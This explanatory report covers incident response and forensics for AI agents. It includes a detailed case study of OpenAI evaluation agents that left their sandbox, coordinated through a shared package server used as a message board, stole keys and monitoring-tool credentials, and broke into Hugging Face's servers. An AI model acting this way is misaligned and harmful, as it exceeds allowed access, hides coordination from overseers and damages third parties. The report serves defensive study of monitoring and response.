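# Incident response and forensics when an autonomous AI agent causes damage

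## How agents act and how incidents are handled

Incident response is the work of detecting a harmful event on an organisation's computer systems, stopping it, finding its cause and repairing the damage. Digital forensics is the part of that work that preserves and interprets evidence. Both developed to deal with human intruders and malicious software. AI agents have added a different kind of case, in which a program the organisation itself installed deletes a database, sends files to the wrong people or breaks into someone else's servers. In some of these cases an attacker has manipulated the agent, but in others no attacker is involved.

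An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines agents similarly in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026), but reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of coordinated agents that divide a long task among themselves. Organisations are adopting agents faster than they are developing ways to oversee them. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) cite research by their employer, the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 74% of organisations expect to use agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% say they have a mature way of governing them.

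### One request, step by step

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, runs on the user's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it handles a harmless request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. When the user types a one-sentence request, the scaffold puts a long list of other material before it. The list starts with general instructions and a description of every tool, including one that runs commands on the computer, one that updates a plan, a web search, and whatever the user has added, such as a weather service. The scaffold then adds notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions, and the name of the current folder.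 All of this, including the request, goes into the context window, which is all the input the model has when it produces its next output. Developers measure the window's maximum length in tokens, or word fragments.

The model now produces a chain of thought, which is text reasoning about how to do the task, and a tool call, which here is a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the list under the same identification number as the call, and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then produces more reasoning and perhaps another call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another call, such as "I added a diagram".

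Every action an agent takes passes through the scaffold as text, so a transcript, the stored record of one run, can show investigators each action along with the reasoning before it and the result after it. Investigators have no such record for a human intruder. But the agent's closing message is also model output and may not match what changed on the machine, so investigators have to check it against the files.

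The user's copy of the list is also incomplete. OpenAI's server adds a system message that the user's computer does not supply. The server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted version that only the server can decrypt. Bolin explains that for customers who have opted out of data storage, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. In those cases, recovering the full reasoning after an incident would require both OpenAI and the customer to cooperate. When the list grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. An investigator needs the earlier copy to learn what was in the model's context before the replacement.

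### Where a run leaves traces

Besides the transcript, an investigator needs the model's exact version and settings, because a developer can change the version without changing the product's name. The investigator also needs the scaffold's code and logs, because the fault may be there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it didn't receive all of the error messages.

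Tools keep logs too, often on another company's servers, and these can show whether a call did what the transcript suggests. The agent uses credentials, meaning passwords and keys, to access other systems. Those systems record an account name, so if the agent works through an employee's account, its deletions and the employee's can look identical in the log. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the scaffold saves from one run and loads into a later one, so the text that led to the damage may have been written weeks earlier. An agent may also start sub-agents for parts of a job. Each has its own context window and transcript, and the agent that started them may receive only their reports.

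Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to log prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents and the identity behind each interaction, and to link these records with shared identifiers so that investigators can follow one chain of events across several agents. Outsiders rarely see these records. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and usually lack sensitive records such as the chain of thought.

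### What counts as an incident

The most widely shared definition comes from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
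- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- "harm to property, communities or the environment".

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", which includes near misses. An agent that wipes a customer database has caused an incident even if nobody is hurt, because Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property. If a permission check blocks the deletion, the attempt is a hazard. The definition covers intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as harm that arises from interactions between several agents.

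The definition is for counting and reporting incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) repeat it in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* and state that they offer no guidance on what to do after an incident.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on that guidance, and its staff have proposed dividing the subject into two categories. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction. Attacks include prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user or operator. The second category includes reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The division makes sense for writing manuals, but it helps less early in a response, when a responder may not yet know whether an outsider planted the instruction that made an agent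 empty a folder. This report covers damage done through an agent's own actions, with or without an attacker, so it includes incidents from both categories. It does not cover model theft or a chatbot's bad advice.

### The response lifecycle

Most response plans derive from NIST Special Publication 800-61. Its second revision, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* of 2012, set out a cycle of four phases. Preparation means training a team, getting its tools ready and adding safeguards to reduce the number of incidents. Detection and analysis means establishing that something has gone wrong, and what. Containment, eradication and recovery means limiting the harm, removing its source and restoring normal service. Post-incident activity produces a report on the cause, the cost and the steps that would prevent a repeat, which informs the next round of preparation. Responders often move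 back and forth between phases, such as when they look for other infected machines while cleaning one.

In April 2025 NIST replaced the guide with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It explains that the earlier cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and an organisation cannot wait until the end to act on what it has learned. Revision 3 therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its general scheme for managing security risk. The examples for agents in this table are illustrations.

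| Function | What it is for | Phase in the 2012 cycle | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting strategy, policy and authority | Preparation | Deciding who may shut an agent down |
| Identify | Understanding current risks; collecting lessons | Preparation; its "Improvement" category also serves every later phase | Listing each agent and the accounts it can use |
| Protect | Putting safeguards in place | Preparation | Narrow permissions, working backups, logs |
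| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises | Detection and analysis | An alert on an unusual series of tool calls |
| Respond | Acting on a detected incident | Containment, eradication and recovery | Stopping the run, removing access, finding the cause |
| Recover | Restoring systems and operations | Containment, eradication and recovery | Restoring deleted files |

The new revision covers technique in much less detail, since Nelson and colleagues think it changes too fast for a fixed document. The advice on evidence applies to agents with little change. Responders should work out the sequence of events, look for underlying as well as immediate causes, record their own actions, and preserve the integrity of what they collect. A formal chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and how it is known to be unaltered, may not always be necessary. Nelson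 and colleagues also warn that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal operations.

### What agents change

When an AI agent causes damage, the account it uses is often authorised to access the affected systems. Nelson and colleagues define an incident as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or a security policy, and all seven of their examples involve an attacker. An agent that deletes records with a valid password, on a job its user gave it, does not fit that definition neatly. If the organisation has no policy for agents, its staff could disagree about whether the deletion is an incident.

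Detection is harder for the same reason. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that an attack on an AI system need not involve malware, a stolen password or a network intrusion, and when someone talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network traffic looks like any other successful request. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a workshop on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that responders have to contain an agent based on what it is authorised to do. The traditional method of cutting off a section of the network may leave the agent's permissions elsewhere untouched.

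Agents are also inconsistent. In ordinary software, the same input usually produces the same fault, so an engineer can reproduce it, repair it and show that the repair works. A model may respond differently to the same prompt, as Microsoft explains on its security blog, so one clean test after a repair proves very little. If a fault appears in 5% of runs and the repair has done nothing, 20 clean runs in a row will still happen 36% of the time, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators should rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. Lambros puts more weight on saving the conditions needed to reproduce a run, but both approaches require recording to start before the incident.

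A single fault can also affect many agents at once, because a company may run hundreds of copies with the same model, instructions and tools, and a flaw in any of these is present in every copy. Microsoft gives the example of a gap in a safety filter that lets through thousands of harmful outputs before a person has looked at the first. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a mild case involving a chatbot model rather than an agent. Ezell and colleagues cite this episode partly because even OpenAI was unsure of the cause. It suspected that several changes, which each seemed beneficial, had caused harm in combination.

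When an AI agent causes damage, there may be no intruder to find. In a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues mention, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left it unusable. Nobody had broken in. The useful question in such a case is why the agent acted as it did, because the possible causes (prompt injection, an aim learned in training that misfires in a new situation, or a fault in a tool or the scaffold) call for different repairs. Several causes can also combine, as when a malicious web page supplies an instruction and poor filtering lets it through.

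### What carries over

Specialists disagree about how well traditional incident response methods work for AI systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for systems whose reasons for acting cannot be observed, and warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than necessary. In the programme of the NIST workshop, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike likewise says that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived and often unlogged. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, says in the same programme that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", because the planning cycle is the same and only the assets and the ways they fail are new.

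This is testimony from practitioners, some of whom sell response services, and none of it compares an old plan with a new one in a real incident. Even the critics mostly want better visibility and control within the existing stages, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* describes a framework that keeps NIST's lifecycle and adapts each phase. *AIR* (2026) goes further and builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's own loop. That could make the response much faster, but it depends partly on how well the agent reasons, and many incidents happen because the agent reasoned badly.

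The way people run the response changes least. Microsoft still wants one person clearly in command, staff who can raise an alarm early without fear of blame, and honest communication about what responders know and what they only suspect. It also still gives priority to stopping the harm, while the investigation proceeds at the same time. Responders need to take some care when stopping an agent, because killing the process can erase evidence that exists nowhere else. They have to know beforehand which records will disappear soonest.

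## Detecting and containing an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider it the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about, and that the immediate consequences were limited.

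Both companies published dated accounts, which makes the case unusually useful to responders. The fullest is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, which gives the times of many events to the minute. OpenAI was reporting on its own failure, but it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) separately examines the agents' conduct.

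The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers, and many sandboxes shared one credential for it. Most of the trouble came through Artifactory. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

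### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's investigators later found that an agent first wrote a stray file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became an unplanned message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them the credential.

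By 26 May agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. On the same day, agents created a repository on Hugging Face through a different OpenAI service, using six Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not describe any decision that followed.

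On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for machines that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two days later agents were running their own commands on the Artifactory server.

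OpenAI does not explain the advice. The responders had correctly identified the source, and a port sweep is not surprising from an agent taking a hacking test, so they may have felt that they had explained the activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Without that reasoning, it is unclear what to fix. Better training or clearer criteria would help if the staff misread the risk, but training would not help if they thought they had no authority to stop a research run.

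Pausing the evaluation looks like the better choice even given only what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, though this is easier to judge in hindsight than it was on that Saturday. They knew that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages, and that agents were using a shared server to get at other machines. Neither was part of the test, and a pause would have meant losing some time and computing. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

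### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, and it stopped working. On 5 July, after a further alert, responders found an unauthorised account and repositories, along with add-on scripts that could run commands. Some person or program had administrator control. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They were right to preserve the storage before the rebuild, which wiped the message board. Without that storage, OpenAI would presumably have had much less to work from when it reconstructed the events of May and June.

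A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after a security incident was opened. Responders removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

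The repair of the compromised server was quick and fairly thorough, but it addressed only part of the problem. After fixing the flaw that the agents had used, OpenAI started more agents on the same kind of task, still without the usual filters and still connected to the same service. A human intruder who loses access has to find a way back in, but here OpenAI itself put agents back on the service as part of normal work. The research model had also gone through training while the message board and the internet route existed, and wiping the board did not remove anything the model might have learned from it.

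When OpenAI restarted the evaluations, the leaders in charge of detection and response either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. An internal team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June.

### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face production server. Twenty-six minutes later, live Hugging Face credentials were on the board, where any other agent could use them. Agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). In total, they ran code on 41 servers and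 downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's chronology lists no internal alert between the restart and 19 July. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI does not mention any warning from the blocked attempt.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which language models sort through security data to separate real signals from daily noise; correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. The security-training company TryHackMe, which has built an exercise around the case, adds that the alert's severity was not raised and the on-call team was not paged, which delayed the response. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face's listed repairs include a change that lets a serious alert page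 a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents were active for about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Their last action came after the security team had cut network access. The agents spent a little under two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, counting from the first leak of server settings in OpenAI's chronology.

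Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the incident to the police, though Booth notes that it did not yet know OpenAI's models were responsible. Its staff first tried to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish responders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

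The 16 July disclosure named no attacker and said the model behind the agents was unknown. It reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and left open whether customers' data was affected. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this the correct level of certainty for a first notice.

### The alert of 19 July

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

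Two days later, on a Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led to a shutdown. It concerned odd account activity around Artifactory, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. These are the main events of that day in OpenAI's chronology:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal further credentials and read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to the monitoring tool |
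| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take full control of the server beneath it |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:00 | An agent replaces part of the test's own machinery, which other agents are connecting to |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs "shortly after investigating the initial alert". The first stop came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the worst of that day's damage to OpenAI's own network happened in between. OpenAI must have spent some of that time finding out what the alert meant. But responders can pause agents while they investigate, and agents left running keep changing the systems that investigators are trying to examine.

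The agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used them, but anyone relying on that tool's records afterwards has to check whether they did. An investigator would also worry about an entry for 17:11, before the responders began stopping runs, that records the deletion of programs and storage volumes the agents had created. The entry does not identify who deleted them, but if the agents did, they were removing evidence.

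### Access that outlived the run

Some of the agents active on 19 July were part of a separate evaluation and ran on a different internal model with its own later training. They used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

A service like Artifactory identifies users by tokens, which the server signs with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make a token that grants administrator access, and the server will accept it as genuine. Agents had stolen Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Earlier activity had also left key material and code for making tokens in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone connected to it could read without logging in. The new agents found this material and used it. They could make a new token whenever they wanted, so they did not need to hide a program on the server to keep their access.

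Ending the original run, deleting the accounts it had created, or shutting down the model that had stolen the key could not have prevented this, because the access lasted as long as the server trusted the old key. Responders usually check what an intruder can still reach. With agents, they also have to check what the next agent could find and use.

### How two investigations became one

The agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI's responders found the account and preserved its contents before removing them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials.

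On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, presents this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI's technical report more cautiously describes the match as making a single incident possible, which is reasonable because more than one thief can hold the same stolen credential. Hugging Face then supplied stronger evidence. Its investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside platform. The server name is hard to explain if the incidents were unrelated, because the server was internal to OpenAI.

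OpenAI went public the next day. The connection depended on saving the files before taking them down, because a responder in a hurry could have deleted the account's contents and destroyed the clue. The companies had been in contact on 17 July and could have made the connection then by swapping lists of technical traces, if Hugging Face had already found the server's name.

### Containment

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (small groups of programs) that the agents had started on OpenAI's servers. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. These counts include only what responders found, so the true totals may be higher.

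The wider measures went well beyond those of 5 July. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, initially cut off outbound network access for every job in the research environment, and required a stronger sandbox. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. This time it removed Artifactory from the environment instead of repairing it.

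By 23 July, OpenAI had also locked away the research model family's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and staff had reported that every job using those models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had little traffic.

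That was six days after the model family had supposedly been shut off. An AI developer saves many checkpoints of a model as it trains, and staff may be using several of them for different experiments. An order to shut down "the model" stops only the copies that someone has listed. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task, which would at least spare responders from hunting for each one. Locking weights has no close equivalent in ordinary incident response, where responders can shut a human intruder out of a network but cannot stop the intruder from acting elsewhere.

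### Neither a security alert nor a safety alert

OpenAI acknowledges that what its agents did fell between its existing categories of safety and security incident. A team noticed strange behaviour in a model in May. There was a network alert in June, an outage and then a compromised server in early July, and odd account activity on 19 July. Within a company, such signals naturally go to different teams, each with its own usual question. Security staff ask whether an outsider has got in, and on 27 June the answer was no. Researchers who catch a model cheating tend to ask how to patch the task, since models often cheat on tests and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen. Staff asking either question would not naturally go on to consider whether a group of cooperating agents should be allowed to continue.

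The usual labels did not help much afterwards either. Under the division that NIST staff have proposed, OpenAI had a malfunction, while Hugging Face plainly had a break-in. Yet much of OpenAI's work in late July, such as replacing keys and rebuilding servers, was what any company does after a break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the event primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

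Some security specialists think the first reading was right. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the episode a failure of security operations. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but then connected them all to a shared service with network access. Web browser designers have assumed for years that a sandbox will eventually fail, and they limit what an attacker can reach when it does.

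Horatau has a strong case, given how much of the trouble involved Artifactory. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But by 27 June isolation had already failed, and the on-call staff, who could see agents coordinating inside the system, still needed to know how to respond. On 5 July, OpenAI responded more or less as if it had only a security problem, fixing the vulnerability and restarting the agents. Treating the incident only as a model misbehaving would have been no better, because a stolen signing key still works after the model is retrained.

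### The new escalation rules

OpenAI has since written rules for who must act on such signals and how quickly. The rules start with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks an agent's reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, reward hacking, attempts to bypass safeguards and similar conduct. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its stronger Astra models use tools for any purpose.

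OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody argued for stopping it. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Eventually, the company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

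Chain-of-thought alerts are only one way in. OpenAI is drafting a scale of severity for model behaviour and security signals alike, with a set response at each level. It names three kinds of behaviour that the scale will cover:

- attempts to get past a boundary;
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs;
- getting round another company's security controls.

The message board would count under the second of these even if it caused no damage. The rules are also meant to settle who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. A post-mortem written for security chiefs similarly calls for a named human owner for agents and for shutdown authority agreed in advance, according to one of its authors on the page for SANS's *SEC536*, a security course.

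If the rules had applied in July and the alert of 19 July had counted as severe, the runs should have paused by about 12:33 UTC, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rules would have worked less well on 11 July, when the agents took only 26 minutes to get from the first leak to sharing live credentials. A 30-minute notice followed by a 30-minute decision takes an hour. Rules on this timescale can shorten a long intrusion, but a fast step will often be finished before anyone has to decide.

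The definition of a false positive also matters a great deal. On 27 June, responders correctly attributed the port sweep to an authorised hacking test. Under the new rules, a tired responder could still assume that activity is harmless because its source is known. The list of triggers should make that mistake less likely, provided the final version still includes coordination between agents. Restarts need equally clear criteria, because resuming on 7 July did at least as much harm as continuing on 27 June. OpenAI now reviews each type of work separately before resuming it with restricted network access and monitoring.

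### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The timing is plausible, since about 76 hours passed between the first outside connection after the restart and the first leak from a Hugging Face server, with plenty of activity to detect. The agents were also frank in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and another declined to join in because the activity was "clearly unethical". Misconduct is easier to detect with a monitor that reads such passages than with one that sees only network traffic. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind for many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but it had not switched them on for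 these evaluations. Extending them to evaluations is a real improvement, regardless of exactly how much earlier they would have caught this incident.

The figure of "more than a day" is less reliable. After the incident, OpenAI used its investigators' findings to improve the monitor's recall (the share of relevant behaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, then tested the improved monitor on the same incident. A good result shows that the monitor would recognise a repeat, but it is much weaker evidence of what an unadjusted monitor would have done in July, or of how the current one will do on an incident that looks different.

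OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Its retrospective reviews covered millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000, a million harmless runs would produce 100 false alarms, each with a 30-minute time limit. The problem is worse in a hacking test, because harmless runs are full of attempted exploits. Responders who clear false alarms all day will get used to dismissing alarms. The activity was also spread over many runs, with one agent finding a credential and another using it, so the activity in each transcript could look minor to a monitor that checks them one at a time.

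A page only helps if somebody acts on it. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and security staff had one alert two weeks before it and another six days before it. OpenAI had no rule requiring a pause after a warning, so the 30-minute limit may matter more than the monitor that triggers it.

A fairer test would run the pre-incident version of the monitor on July's transcripts, mixed with many ordinary ones. On-call staff who did not know which were which would then decide, within the time limit, what to pause. OpenAI could run this test with records it already has.

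## What to capture before an agent is shut down

Ending an agent's process can erase the text the model was working from, which is often the best evidence of why the agent acted. A responder has to decide what to save, and in what order, while the agent may still be causing harm. Forensic examiners face the same problem with ordinary computers, and they collect the shortest-lived evidence first.

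### The order of volatility

Volatile evidence disappears when a process ends, a machine restarts or a retention period runs out. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, ranked the contents of a typical computer by how quickly they vanish. Their document, known as RFC 3227, belongs to the numbered series in which internet engineers publish standards and good practice. Responders should work down this list:

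1. the processor's registers and cache, which hold what it is handling at that instant;
2. main memory, along with the tables of network routes and running programs;
3. temporary files;
4. the disk;
5. relevant logs and monitoring data on other machines;
6. the physical set-up of the machine and the layout of the network;
7. archives, such as backup tapes.

Brezinski and Killalea tell responders to collect evidence before analysing it, and to finish collecting before shutting a machine down. A shutdown clears the memory, and an intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy evidence. Even disconnecting the machine from the network is risky, because some malicious programs wipe their traces when they lose their connection.

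NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006) prioritizes data sources by their volatility, their likely value, and the effort needed to collect them. An examiner with little time might skip short-lived data that is hard to extract and unlikely to matter. For a running machine, NIST puts network connections and login sessions ahead of memory, since a connection can time out while the examiner copies memory.

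The guide also compares an orderly shutdown, which closes open files and deletes temporary ones, with pulling out the power cord, which preserves the temporary files but can corrupt data. Stopping an agent involves a similar choice. Many agents run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Some containers delete those files as soon as the program inside exits normally, so an orderly stop can destroy more evidence than an abrupt one.

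### Chain of custody

Investigators also need to be able to show that what they saved is genuine. They do this with a chain of custody, a record of who found each item, when and where, who has held or examined it since, how they stored it, and when it changed hands. NIST's guide suggests appointing one person as custodian, solely responsible for labelling items and recording what people do with them. If it is unclear whether anyone will need the evidence in a legal or disciplinary case, the guide's default is to preserve it.

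Examiners check that a copy is exact by comparing its hash with the original's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. They then analyse a second copy and leave the first alone.

A hash can only show that a file has not changed since someone calculated the code. Until then an agent may have been able to edit its own logs, because it often runs under an account with permission to write to them. Custody in any useful sense begins when a copy reaches storage that none of the agent's credentials can alter. This matters in practice, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool in July 2026. Responders should keep the hashes somewhere else again, or anyone who replaces a file could replace its hash too. (A record that was false when the agent wrote it is a separate problem, which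 a later section covers.)

Brezinski and Killalea advise noting how far each machine's clock differs from UTC. An agent's evidence may come from the deployer, the model provider and several outside services, each with its own clock. If an agent makes a call every five seconds and two of those clocks differ by 40 seconds, an investigator who trusts both will match each call with the effects of one made eight calls earlier or later.

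### Rebuilding the order for an agent

AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an incident, attempts to adapt the order to agents. It starts with the live session, then the process's memory, the agent's local files, the provider's records, the logs of the tools it used, anything it published or sent, and the recollections of the people involved. The playbook draws on public accounts of real incidents but is, by its own description, "not yet battle-tested".

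It makes sense to put the live session first, though it may be less fragile than the playbook suggests. The playbook treats the context window as lost when the process ends. But in a loop like the one Bolin describes, the scaffold keeps the conversation in its own memory, and many scaffolds also write it to disk. *AgentDFIR*, an open-source program for collecting evidence from coding agents such as Codex CLI and Claude Code, is built around the transcripts and configuration files that these agents leave on the user's machine. It is worth checking before an incident whether a deployer's own scaffold saves the conversation to disk, and how completely.

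An agent can also lose the text while it is still running, through compaction, in which the scaffold shortens an overlong conversation. AI Investigations describes a 2026 case in which an agent built with OpenClaw kept deleting email despite repeated commands to stop, until its operator killed the process at the machine. The central question in that case is what compaction removed from the agent's context, and the accepted explanation is the operator's own reconstruction.

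This table lists what a responder may need. The lifetimes are typical ones, and a particular system may differ.

| Artefact | Where it is | How long it lasts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact context window | Scaffold's memory; often a session file | Until the process ends or compaction occurs, unless a file survives | What did the model have in view when it acted? |
| Chain of thought | Transcript, if the provider returns it; otherwise the provider's servers | As long as the transcript, or the provider's retention period | What reasoning did the model write before acting? |
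| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Scaffold's configuration; the provider may add its own | Until someone edits it | What was the agent under orders to do? |
| Tool definitions and versions | Scaffold's configuration; the tool's server | Until the next update, which may be automatic | Did the tool match its description? |
| Model identifier and sampling settings | Requests, responses and configuration | Until the logs expire | Can anyone rerun the agent under the same conditions? |
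| Memory and retrieved documents | Memory files, databases, outside websites | Until someone, or the agent, overwrites them | Did the text behind the action come from an earlier run or an outsider? |
| Sub-agent messages | Each sub-agent's own session | Sometimes only until the sub-agent finishes | Which agent chose the action, and on what information? |
| Pending and scheduled tasks | Job queues, schedulers, outside services | Until they run | Is more damage on its way? |
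| Credentials in use | Identity service; scaffold's settings | Minutes to months | What could the agent reach, and under whose name? |
| Container state | The machine running the agent | Until the platform deletes or replaces the container | What files and programs did the agent leave behind? |
| Logs of the systems the agent acted on | The deployer or other companies | Days to years | What actually changed? |
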